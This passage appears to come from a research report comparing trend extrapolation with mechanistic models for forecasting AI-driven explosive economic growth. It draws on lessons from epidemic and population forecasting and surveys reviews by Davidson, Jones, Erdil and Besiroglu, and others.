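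The method works because a tax is a higher price to a buyer, and buyers have faced higher prices before. Heckman stresses that the forecaster needs both a correct model and a way to describe the new policy as a change in something that has varied in the past. That variation must also have covered a wide enough range, a problem Marschak avoided by assuming that the relationships were linear.

Growth modelers try to meet this requirement by treating AI as more of something familiar, so that an AI worker counts as another worker and an AI researcher as another researcher. Economists forecast demand for a new product in a similar way, by treating it as a new combination of characteristics that existing products already have. Jones and Tonetti use the computer industry, where automation has already been fast, as a precedent for their faster scenario. This approach is reasonable, but it has a serious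 problem, which is that the forecasts can go far outside the range of past data. US research effort grew by about 5% a year after 1948, while an AI forecast may involve a tenfold increase within a few years.

### What the exponent of a growth curve contains

The exponent B of a fitted growth curve combines the effects of fertility, saving, research and institutions, and it may change when one of them does. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for B shows how much fertility alone can change it. In the table, λ is 1 and β is 3.1 throughout, and only the choice of which inputs are accumulable varies.

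| Accumulable inputs | η | B | Effect on the growth rate when GWP doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and capital | 0.9 | 0.18 | rises by 13% |
| Capital only | 0.3 | −0.61 | falls by 34% |
| AI workers and capital | 0.95 | 0.21 | rises by 16% |

B changes sign in the middle row even though ideas are no harder to find than before, and it does so even if research effort still rises in step with output. A curve fitted to data from before and after the fertility decline is a compromise that describes neither period.

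AI that replaces labour would be another change of this kind, and we can't tell its direction from the curve. B might become positive again, as in the bottom row, or stay negative if people remained essential to some tasks. Extending the hyperbola through the arrival of AI assumes that AI will restore the feedback that falling fertility removed, at about the same strength, while extending the 2% trend assumes that it won't.

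### Which parameters of the models would carry over

In a mechanistic model, modellers can represent this change by raising η, but the other parameters still come from the period before it. Lucas's argument was about people's choices and expectations, and he treated changes in technology as a separate source of parameter drift. AI could affect the parameters both by changing technology and by changing what people choose and expect.

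β is the best candidate for a fixed feature of the world, since how quickly ideas get harder to find may depend more on nature than on who is looking. But estimates of it vary greatly between periods. Roodman calculates what his fitted curve implies about research since 10,000 BCE. In this report's notation, β is about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.18, compared with 4.0 in US data since 1930. With λ at 1, r is about 1.25 over the long run and only 0.25 in the modern data. Ideas may have become much harder to find recently. The two calculations may also measure different things, because Roodman's model assumes that research always receives the same share of output, whereas formal research budgets have grown faster than output. Either way, the modern value isn't obviously permanent.

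λ looks more like a product of how people organise research. Human researchers duplicate one another's work partly because they keep results secret or hear about them late. A growing field may also have to recruit less able people. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able and could share results immediately, which would raise λ. But identical copies might also keep having the same ideas, which would lower it. Data on human researchers can't settle which effect is larger.

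Jones and Tonetti take their upper limits on σ from studies of capital and labour, and these limits depend on how many tasks firms hand to machines when wages rise. Suppose σ is 0.3, labour earns two thirds of income, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms reassign no tasks, they use about 3% less labour per machine. If they hand 1% of labour's tasks to machines, they use about 6% less, and the measured elasticity is 0.6. How many tasks they hand over depends on what machines can almost do already, so an elasticity measured before AI may not apply afterwards.

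Substitution between tasks should be more stable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes. Tilling the soil is the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor.

Saving and investment rates are the most exposed to the Lucas critique. Roodman's model holds them constant, which he admits is a problem when circumstances change radically. Two of Lucas's other examples suggest how much this could matter.

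In one of Lucas's examples, a government offers firms a tax credit for buying equipment. A standard estimate treated the credit as permanent. If firms expect it to last a year and return only about five years later, they hurry to invest, and Lucas calculates that the effect is about 4.5 times as large as the standard estimate. AI could give firms the opposite incentive. A company that expects chips to be much cheaper next year has a reason to wait, so today's investment rate may not continue even if the long-run return is high.

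In the other example, households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. With Lucas's formula and a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a rise in expected income growth from 2% to 4% multiplies this long-run income by about 2.6, even though no one has earned more yet. A rule fitted to past incomes would predict no change in spending, but households would want to save much less. Because the world as a whole can't borrow from its future, interest rates would rise. Lucas also argued that people's responses become predictable only when they and forecasters share a view of what is coming, and they don't share one about AI.

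Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, doubts that any parameter is completely independent of policy, technology and culture. Only 69% of eligible US families took part in one welfare programme, and economists attributed this to the stigma of applying. Modellers treat stigma as a fixed preference, but Rust points out that governments can increase it through publicity. His own models can explain the full fall in disability claims after the Reagan administration's reforms only if stigma increased. Growth models may similarly depend on a preference for people over machines in work such as teaching or nursing. Teaching looks like a permanently human task today, but that may change if people get used to AI teachers.

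### Forecasting contests

Over short horizons, causal models have had little advantage over purely statistical ones, though they might be expected to forecast better if they captured what stays constant. According to Heckman, naive forecasts often beat the structural models economists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Lucas thought more highly of the models' later record, but noted that the Wharton group's published forecasts, which included adjustments for recent errors, were more accurate than its equations alone.

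One response was the vector autoregression, which Christopher Sims promoted from the 1970s. It has one equation for each variable, which predicts that variable from recent values of all the variables. In a model of growth, inflation and interest rates, for example, the equation for inflation uses recent values of all three. Heckman concludes that vector autoregressions described macroeconomic data more accurately than the earlier structural models, though their results were harder to interpret.

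Other economists answered the critique with models built from the decisions of households and firms, the forerunners of today's DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models. Some set the parameters from long-run averages and studies of individual behaviour instead of fitting them to the whole history. These models often matched the data poorly, although their builders cared more about interpretation than fit. Heckman concluded in 1999 that structural models had a mixed record at best, and that neither macroeconomic nor individual data had yielded many stable parameters.

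Only part of this applies to forecasts over decades. A regime rarely changes within a few quarters, so short-run contests mostly reward models that track recent data closely. A better test for AI is whether a model can predict the effect of a change that was absent from its data. Economists have run such tests, but on a much smaller scale:

- Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a large US company that temporarily offered its staff an incentive to retire. Rust reports that structural models predicted the response much more accurately than reduced-form ones.
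- Todd and Wolpin modelled Mexican families using only those who had not received a new school subsidy, and predicted the behaviour of those who had reasonably well.
- Misra and Nair used a model of contact lens salespeople to redesign their pay. The company adopted the plan, the staff responded as predicted, and revenue rose by 9%.

But Robert LaLonde found that economists' estimates of a job training programme's effect typically differed considerably from the results of a randomised trial. Heckman and Hotz replied that the models that passed a check against data from before the programme came close to the trial's results. Rust thinks it is still an open question whether structural models have made policy forecasts much more reliable.

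The three successes are evidence for modelling causes, but they all involved money, which people had responded to before. They met Marschak's requirement more fully than AI does. A model of retirement can treat a bonus as extra income, but nobody has observed an economy where employers can buy a substitute for every worker.

The evidence on Lucas's own explanation is also mixed. Heckman finds no clear sign that policy changes altered the relationships in fitted macroeconomic models, but he is certain that the supply shocks of the 1970s did. AI would resemble a supply shock more than a policy change, so it is more likely to disrupt old relationships, whether or not expectations are the reason.

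### The case for trends

The best argument for extending a trend is that it reflects forces nobody has modelled. Regulation, slow adoption and political resistance all affected past growth, so their average effect is already in the data. A mechanistic model leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Roodman also warns that declaring a complete break with the past adds an assumption that may be unnecessary. He cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that experts make more accurate predictions when they consider how similar cases turned out as well as the details of the case at hand.

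A trend is more trustworthy if it has held through several major changes in the economy. The 2% US trend has continued through the arrival of several major technologies, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The hyperbolic trend is much less trustworthy, because growth has been below it since the 1960s.

But none of those changes made it possible to accumulate labour in general the way capital can be accumulated. The trend may also have lasted because research effort grew enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find, and AI could change one without changing the other by the same amount.

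A forecaster can keep updating a trend, which gives some protection against an unforeseen break, but the correction comes late. Suppose growth jumps from 3% to 10% a year, and the forecaster always predicts the average of the past ten years. The forecast is 3.7% after one year and 6.5% after five, by which time the economy is about 60% larger.

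## What does forecasting of epidemics and populations show about the same choice?

Forecasters of epidemics and populations also choose between fitted curves and mechanistic models, and they usually find out much sooner than economists whether they were right. Neither method is clearly more accurate in these fields. The large errors are still useful because forecasters can often identify which assumption caused them.

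### Farr's bell curve

William Farr, a physician who worked on England's official statistics of deaths, forecast epidemics before anyone knew that microbes caused them. In a letter published in 1840, he showed that deaths from smallpox had risen and fallen in a regular pattern. He returned to the method in 1866, after a member of parliament claimed that the cattle plague spreading through British herds would keep growing exponentially. Farr noticed that cases were still rising, but by a smaller ratio in each four-week period, and predicted that the epidemic would end within months. According to *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, this was probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic.

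Farr never explained his mathematics in full. Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016), in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model*, write his rule as a growth ratio that shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose cases double from 100 to 200, and each later ratio is 80% of the one before. The counts are then 100, 200, 320, 410, 419, 344 and 225. The epidemiologist John Brownlee later worked out that such numbers follow a bell curve:

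new cases at time t = exp(−p·t² + q·t + u)

Forecasters estimate the constants p, q and u from the data. Because p determines how fast the growth ratio falls, they can estimate it while cases are still rising and use it to predict the peak.

The cattle plague ended as Farr predicted. Deaths matched his curve almost exactly, according to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Hackney* for 1865. But Farr's explanation was partly wrong. He thought epidemics fade because fewer susceptible victims remain, which is often true, and also because a disease loses strength each time it passes to a new victim. The authorities were also ordering the slaughter of cows, and Hackney's medical officer believed this had helped the plague spread, because owners who expected no compensation rushed their animals to market. Farr's curve had no term for any of this, so we can't infer from its success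 what ended the plague.

### A bell curve for AIDS

In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States, fitting the curve to annual cases from 1982 to 1987. In their fit, each year's growth ratio was 0.8647 times the previous year's, according to *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007). The forecast follows from that number and the last two years of data.

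The table compares the forecasts with the cases listed in *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group*. The forecasts for 1988 and 1990 come from The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990), and those for 1992 and 1994 come from applying the same factor.

| Year | Forecast of new cases | Cases later counted (adults and adolescents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
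| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1992 | 8,600 | 78,530 |
| 1994 | 2,200 | 71,874 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because health officials widened the definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993. The later count for 1987 is 48% higher than the figure Bregman and Langmuir used. But raising their forecasts by 48% would still give only about 27,000 cases for 1990 and 13,000 for 1992. Bregman and Langmuir expected a total of about 200,000 cases by 1995. States had reported 501,310 by October 1995, according to *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

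Nishiura's main criticism is that the forecast ignored how people get AIDS. HIV typically takes years to cause the disease, so many of the people who would develop it in the 1990s already had the virus when the forecast appeared. A survey in the late 1980s had estimated the number of infected people at five times the number of future AIDS cases the curve implied. The evidence against the forecast was therefore available when it was published. The journal printed two critical editorials in the same issue as the forecast, though its editor said three expert reviewers had urged publication.

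A method called back-calculation uses the information that Bregman and Langmuir left out. It treats the AIDS cases in any year as the sum, over all earlier years, of

infections in that year × share of infected people who develop AIDS after that many years

A forecaster can use the number of AIDS cases so far and the usual delay between infection and illness to estimate how many people were infected in the past, and then how many of them will fall ill in the next few years.

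But back-calculation did not always beat curve fitting. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* (Rothenberg, 1993) compares forecasts of total US cases through 1991, most of them from a review by the General Accounting Office. The actual count was 230,941, or 272,510 after correcting for missed cases.

| Method | Number of models | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves | 5 | 185,000–324,000 |
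| Back-calculation | 2 | 84,000–295,000 |
| Simulations of the epidemic as a whole | 4 | 143,000–750,000 |
| Simulations of individual behaviour | 2 | 240,000–256,000 |

The fitted curves did better as a group than the simulations of the whole epidemic. The simulations of individual behaviour were closest, but there were only two of them. The five fitted curves were carefully chosen. Rothenberg also fitted two simpler curves, a straight line and an exponential, to the data through 1984 and extended them to the end of 1992. The straight line gives 11,068 cases and the exponential gives 9.3 million, compared with an actual total of 284,840.

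Nishiura also describes a Japanese forecast that modelled the delay between infection and AIDS correctly but was still far too high. Its numbers of infected people were wrong because it assumed that infections would increase in a straight line and used a poor estimate of how many infections doctors had missed.

### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

Most mechanistic epidemic models descend from one that Kermack and McKendrick published about two decades after Brownlee's work. It divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered or died (R, which here has nothing to do with research effort):

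dS/dt = −a·S·I/N

dI/dt = a·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

Here a is the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on when everyone else is susceptible, and γ (gamma) is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. If people are infectious for ten days on average, γ is 0.1 a day. Dividing a by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people one case infects at the start. The epidemic grows if R₀ is above 1. As S falls, each case infects fewer people, and the epidemic shrinks once that number drops below one.

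Early case counts are little help in predicting how large the epidemic will become. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate a − γ, so we can estimate only the difference between the two parameters from these counts. The final size depends on their ratio, R₀ = a/γ. If z is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, then 1 − z = exp(−R₀·z). In the table, cases always grow by 10% a day at first.

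| Average infectious period | R₀ | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.3 | 42% |
| 10 days | 2 | 80% |
| 20 days | 3 | 94% |

Doctors can narrow this range by observing how long patients remain infectious. It is harder to know how people will respond. Santillana and colleagues add a factor ρ (rho) by which transmission falls in each generation of cases, whether through public health measures or because people become more careful. The number of people each case infects after t generations is then

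R₀ · (S/N) · ρ^t

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case in a large population and R₀ is 2.

| Fall in transmission per generation | New cases in the third generation | Total cases eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 1) | 8 | most of the population |
| 5% (ρ = 0.95) | 6.9 | about 1,700 |
| 10% (ρ = 0.9) | 5.8 | about 107 |

Chance and missed cases could easily hide the difference between six cases and eight, even though one outbreak ends after infecting about a hundred people and another infects most of a country. The lower rows are also realistic. *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection* points out that many outbreaks slow down well before they could be running out of susceptible people.

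As long as few people have been infected, this version of the model produces Farr's bell curve almost exactly. Santillana and colleagues conclude that forecasters may not need to know what is slowing an epidemic to forecast it reasonably well. That seems right for an outbreak in which new cases quickly reflect changes in transmission. Assuming it for AIDS was a serious mistake, because the count of new patients lagged years behind the spread of the virus.

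### Ebola and the assumption that nothing would change

The best-known failure of a mechanistic forecast came in September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, used a CDC model in which people moved through four stages: susceptible, incubating, infectious and recovered. With no further interventions and no change in behaviour, the model projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that true cases were 2.5 times reported cases, which gave the famous figure of 1.4 million.

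CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) gives a count of 22,092 reported cases five days after that date, including those in Guinea, which the forecast left out. The fair comparison is with the forecast of 550,000, since the 1.4 million includes cases that nobody would have reported. The 550,000 was still about 25 times the reported count. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases.

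The model's short-term forecasts had been good, within 9% of the reported total in each country about two weeks after its data ended. Its long-range scenario was essentially an exponential trend. Meltzer and colleagues expected 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, with the total doubling about every 20 days. Continuing that doubling gives about 390,000 cases by 20 January, and Liberia's faster growth accounts for much of the rest of the projection. A mechanistic model with fixed parameters behaves like a fitted exponential until a large share of the population has been infected, so the equations did little to reduce the usual risk of extending a trend.

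A small change in behaviour was enough to make the forecast wrong. *Understanding Ebola* cites a United Nations estimate that each case was infecting about 1.4 others in September. A 29% fall in transmission would bring that down to 1, and by December the number was below 1. Safer burials and earlier isolation of patients both reduced transmission.

Meltzer and colleagues presented the 550,000 as what would happen without further action, and they warned that forecasts beyond about three months might not be appropriate. They also calculated that the epidemic would nearly be over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later paper by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, described the early estimates as a worst case that helped persuade governments to send aid. A forecast shouldn't count as simply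 wrong if it prompts people to prevent the outcome it predicts.

This defence explains only part of the error. New cases in Liberia peaked in the week of 14–20 September, according to CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), about a week before the forecast came out on 26 September, so the forecast can't have caused the decline. The model's scenarios with more isolation were also too high. In one, isolation starts to increase on 23 September and new cases peak at 1,335 a day. The actual peaks were 509 a week in Liberia and 748 a week in Sierra Leone.

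Other modellers made the same kind of error. Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred. Mechanistic models can allow for changing behaviour. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a 2014 model in which the rates of hospitalisation and safe burial vary over time. The forecaster still has to decide how quickly those rates will change.

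### The first IHME model of COVID-19

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, forecast COVID-19 deaths by fitting a curve directly to death data because it distrusted mechanistic forecasts. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that most early transmission models implied millions of deaths in the United States and Europe unless governments took countermeasures, and that most could not predict when deaths would peak. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that IHME objected to the assumption that everyone mixes at random, which ignores social distancing. In the first version of IHME's model, daily deaths followed a symmetrical bell curve, much like Farr's.

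This avoided the error in the Ebola forecast but led to the opposite one. In April, IHME forecast about 60,000 US deaths in the first wave. According to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, the country passed that number before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July. A symmetrical curve falls as fast as it rises, but US deaths declined slowly, and more than half of the first wave's deaths came after the country reached the forecast total. Epidemiologists criticised the forecast as too optimistic and its method as flawed, though it was reportedly influential in the White House.

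IHME stopped publishing forecasts from the curve alone after 29 April. On 4 May, according to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, it switched to a hybrid that fitted a curve to deaths and then used a transmission model. The curve alone could not represent what would happen if people started meeting again.

### Scoring COVID-19 forecasts

Single failures are a poor basis for comparing methods, because people remember the spectacular ones. The most systematic evidence comes from *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which scored forecasts of weekly US deaths that teams had submitted in advance over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Each forecast was a set of ranges, and scored worse if the ranges were wide or missed the outcome. A baseline model predicted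 that deaths would stay at their latest weekly level.

Of the 28 models, 18 had less error than the baseline, including an ensemble that combined all eligible forecasts each week.

| Model | Error compared with the baseline | How often the 95% range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 39% less | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 37% less | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 36% less | 86% |
| IHME's later transmission model | 21% less | 59% |
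| Baseline | – | 88% |
| Worst individual model | 217% more | 87% |

The most accurate individual models included both mechanistic models and models that mostly fitted patterns in the data, so the comparison doesn't show that either method is better. Models that used extra data, such as people's movements, weren't reliably more accurate. The teams also differed in skill and in how they handled faulty data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the method.

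The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best individual model, but nobody knew beforehand which model that would be. Different models were best in different phases of the pandemic. The ensemble was rarely the best for a given state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

Accuracy fell quickly with the horizon. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, error at 20 weeks was about three to four times as high as at one week. Yet the models' advantage over the baseline grew at first, because the baseline assumes no change, which works well for a week but less well for a month. At one week, 11 models had a better average score than the baseline, and at four weeks 19 did.

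Most models missed changes in direction. They predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. At longer horizons, the largest increase in error came from failing to allow for new waves. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### Population forecasts

Population forecasting offers a test over decades. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling, to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. In millions, with t as the number of years since 1780, it is approximately

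population = 197.3 / (1 + 67.3 · exp(−0.03134·t))

The growth rate falls linearly as population rises toward the ceiling of 197.3 million. Pearl and Reed's data ended when the country had 92 million people, less than half the ceiling, so they had no observations from the second half of the curve. The formula makes that half a mirror image of the first.

| Year | Logistic curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
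|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107 | 106 |
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

Forty years after the last census in the fit, the curve was within 2% of the actual population. This was partly luck, because low birth rates in the 1930s and the start of the baby boom in the 1940s offset each other. The country passed the predicted ceiling in the late 1960s and is now far above it. Like the population hyperbola of 1960, the logistic looked accurate for decades before it failed, but it predicted too few people rather than too many.

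Demographers now mostly use the cohort-component method, which tracks each age group separately. For example, if 99.5% of 100,000 women aged 20 to 24 survive the next five years, there will be 99,500 women aged 25 to 29, plus or minus migration. If the women average 0.1 births a year each, they will add about 50,000 babies, who become the youngest group. The forecaster repeats this for every age group and for men, five years at a time.

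The method's strength is that it uses what is already known about the population. Everyone who will be 30 in twenty years is already 10 years old, so a forecast of that group needs only death rates, which usually change slowly, and migration. The method also shows why a young population keeps growing for decades after families become smaller, which a curve fitted to total population can easily miss.

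But the equations don't predict how many children people will have. American demographers who used the method in the 1930s and 1940s assumed that low birth rates would last, and they missed the baby boom. In the early 1960s many assumed that high birth rates would last, and their forecasts were too high. Both errors came from extending a trend inside a mechanistic model.

The method has been more accurate for the world as a whole. The United Nations' central projections from the 1960s put the population in 2000 at about 6.1 to 6.5 billion, and the actual figure was 6.1 billion. The 1960 hyperbola gave 6.9 billion. The UN came closer because it assumed that birth rates in poor countries would fall. Errors for individual countries also partly cancelled out in the world total, so forecasts for single countries were generally less accurate.

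### How forecasting growth differs

In these cases, mechanistic models had the clearest advantage when they could count people whose future was already partly settled, such as people with HIV or children already born. Growth models have much less information of this kind. Chips wear out within a few years, so the number of AI workers in 2050 will depend mostly on investments that nobody has made yet.

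The Ebola forecast is a closer parallel. An epidemic grows only if each case infects more than one other person on average, just as growth accelerates only if η + r is above 1. Near either threshold, a modest error in a parameter can reverse the long-run forecast. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, but economists have no comparable figure for the maximum size of an economy, and Pearl and Reed's ceiling shows the danger of estimating one from the early part of a curve.

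Epidemiologists can also learn from earlier outbreaks. Meltzer and colleagues, for example, took the incubation period for their model from past Ebola epidemics. Forecasters of the world economy have only one history to learn from. They can also study individual countries, but these share technologies and recessions, so they aren't independent tests.

Economists also have to wait much longer than epidemiologists to find out whether a forecast was right. Cramer and colleagues could compare models over 79 weeks in 55 places, and IHME replaced its curve after less than six weeks. Data on gross world product since 1960 allow only three separate tests of a 20-year forecast. A test that long could expose a bad forecast of explosive growth only after the growth had either happened or become long overdue.

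## What have reviews since 2021 agreed on, and where do they differ?

Since 2021, economists and AI researchers have published several broad reviews of whether AI could cause explosive growth. The reviews use mostly the same models, but their conclusions range from very unlikely to more likely than not.

Davidson wrote the first of these reviews for his employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year would be developed by 2100. If economists could be confident that growth would stay near 3%, her forecast would have to be wrong.

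### How Davidson reached his probability

Davidson compared three "stories" about growth. The standard story extends the steady growth of the leading economies, and the explosive growth story extends the long acceleration of gross world product (GWP). According to the ignorance story, nobody understands the causes of either trend well enough to rule out another acceleration or to count on one.

The experts in the survey Davidson used favoured the standard story. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because the organisers had shown the experts growth data only for 1900–2000 and had not asked about AI or unlikely outcomes.

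Davidson also thought Roodman's hyperbola was too aggressive, because it starts from a growth rate about twice the real one. His alternative starts from recent growth. Each time GWP rises by 60%, it multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn at random from the historical record, with recent periods more likely to be drawn. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years.

Growth models did most to shape his conclusion. Davidson put about 75% on semi-endogenous models being the right explanation of recent steady growth. In these models, growth slows this century as population growth slows, unless AI replaces workers, in which case it explodes. He therefore considered a continuation of present growth less likely than a slowdown:

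| Growth in GWP per person this century | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5–5% | about 25% |
| Average below 1.5% | about 40% |

(The figures add up to more than 100% because he rounded them.)

The 30% chance of explosive growth depends heavily on when sufficiently capable AI arrives. Davidson estimated the chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a skilled person can do remotely. He gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's framework, which he thought implied a 50% chance, and 15% each to surveys of AI experts, which implied 45%, and an earlier study of his own, which implied 15%. The weighted average is 44%. If all of the explosive outcomes involved such AI, the chance of explosive growth once it existed would be about two-thirds.

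The report's main conclusion is a more cautious "more than 10%". Davidson got this by multiplying two minimums, a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance above one third that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu quote the table's 30% chance of explosive growth as if it assumed that advanced AI had arrived, but Davidson's figure includes the chance that it never does. On their reading, his overall probability would be about 13%. Davidson warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, so the exact number matters less than his refusal to rule out explosive growth, a slowdown or more of the same.

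### Benjamin Jones's objections

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of the report, the economist Benjamin Jones called growth of 30% very unlikely, without giving a probability. He first objected to the argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. That ratio depends on which ancient growth rate one picks. If growth started at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. He argued that the safer lesson from history is that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

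Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it is unprecedented, though it is not a reason to expect such growth.

Jones also considered what 30% annual growth would involve. Income in the United States is already about 100 times what a person needs to survive, and 25 years of such growth would multiply it by another 700. New technology on that scale would need new infrastructure, as aircraft needed airports, and would meet resistance from the owners and workers it displaced.

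Davidson answered that much of the increase could come from goods that already exist. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods a year, about 100 times the world average, and at 30% growth everyone could reach that level in 18 years. Jones objected that this was a different argument. Poor countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and growth models don't explain how AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought AI could at least supply missing skills, since skilled migrants to poor countries typically earn high salaries.

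The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Jones accepted that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a sustained one, and Davidson agreed that longer periods are less likely. Davidson's definition requires roughly a decade of such growth, which would multiply income about fourteenfold.

### The later reviews

Trammell and Korinek's survey, revised in September 2025, covers what growth theory implies if machines can do essentially all work. It puts the main models in common notation and gives no probabilities. In almost all of the models, fully automating production raises growth dramatically, even if people still do the research. The effects of automating research alone are less certain.

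Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections and judged how likely each objection was to be decisive. The objections include regulation, inputs that are hard to accumulate, slow automation, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, and a preference for goods made by people. They found none of these decisive and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

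In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy had already debated whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would raise growth to at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more.

| Who | Assumes advanced AI arrives? | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | no | about 30% by 2100 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | no | about 50% by 2100 |
| Besiroglu in the debate | yes | 65% |
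| Clancy in the debate | yes | 10–20% |

Besiroglu's figures are consistent with each other, since he thought AI of this kind was about 80% likely this century, and 65% of 80% is 52%. Clancy's figure is far below the two-thirds that Davidson's numbers imply, so Clancy and Davidson disagree mainly about economics and much less about when AI will arrive.

In his 2026 essay, Charles Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth, but he gives no odds and expects weak links to delay most of the gains. He adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. Conversable Economist concludes from the essay that the effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. That timescale is the blogger's interpretation, although it fits the essay's argument.

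Chan and colleagues asked a narrower question in September 2026, whether automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months. They considered four obstacles:

- **Diminishing returns.** The estimates of r they use suggest that these would not prevent an explosion.
- **Computing power and data.** The evidence on computing is mixed. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, but AI can learn from its own attempts in fields such as coding, where a computer can check the result.
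- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** These need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, though nobody has measured which tasks will hold out.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

They conclude that an explosion in AI capability is possible, but that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one. They do not forecast gross world product (GWP). They also allow that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

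### Shared authors, shared funders and changes of mind

These reviews are less independent than one might assume from their number. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson, Roodman and Clancy and helped to fund Erdil and Besiroglu's paper. Anton Korinek commented on drafts of that paper and of Davidson's report, and wrote the survey with Trammell. He and Davidson are also co-authors on both Chan and colleagues' paper and the 2026 model of AI research. Charles and Benjamin Jones, who are more sceptical, developed the weak-links model of AI with Philippe Aghion. Several of Chan and colleagues' co-authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. Agreement among people who read one another's drafts and use the same equations is weaker evidence than agreement among people who work independently, though these ties don't make the arguments wrong.

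Erdil and Besiroglu appear to have become more confident. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast later described them as convinced that explosive growth will come, though they doubted that AI research would cause an intelligence explosion and did not expect advanced AI before 2045. The change may be smaller than it looks, because their earlier even odds included the chance that widespread automation doesn't happen this century. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which gives them a financial interest in the answer.

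Davidson's view of what would start an explosion has changed. In 2021 he thought it would take AI that rapidly automated a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology. In the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5% of other tasks is enough, because the model gives research on software and chips unusually high returns.

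### Where the reviews agree

Nobody in these reviews disputes that standard models predict much faster growth if AI can replace people in nearly all tasks. Clancy accepted Besiroglu's account of the models and questioned only how far to trust them. An early example of such a model is Robin Hanson's from 2001, in which the price of computing halves every two years. According to Davidson, growth in this model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once computers can do all work.

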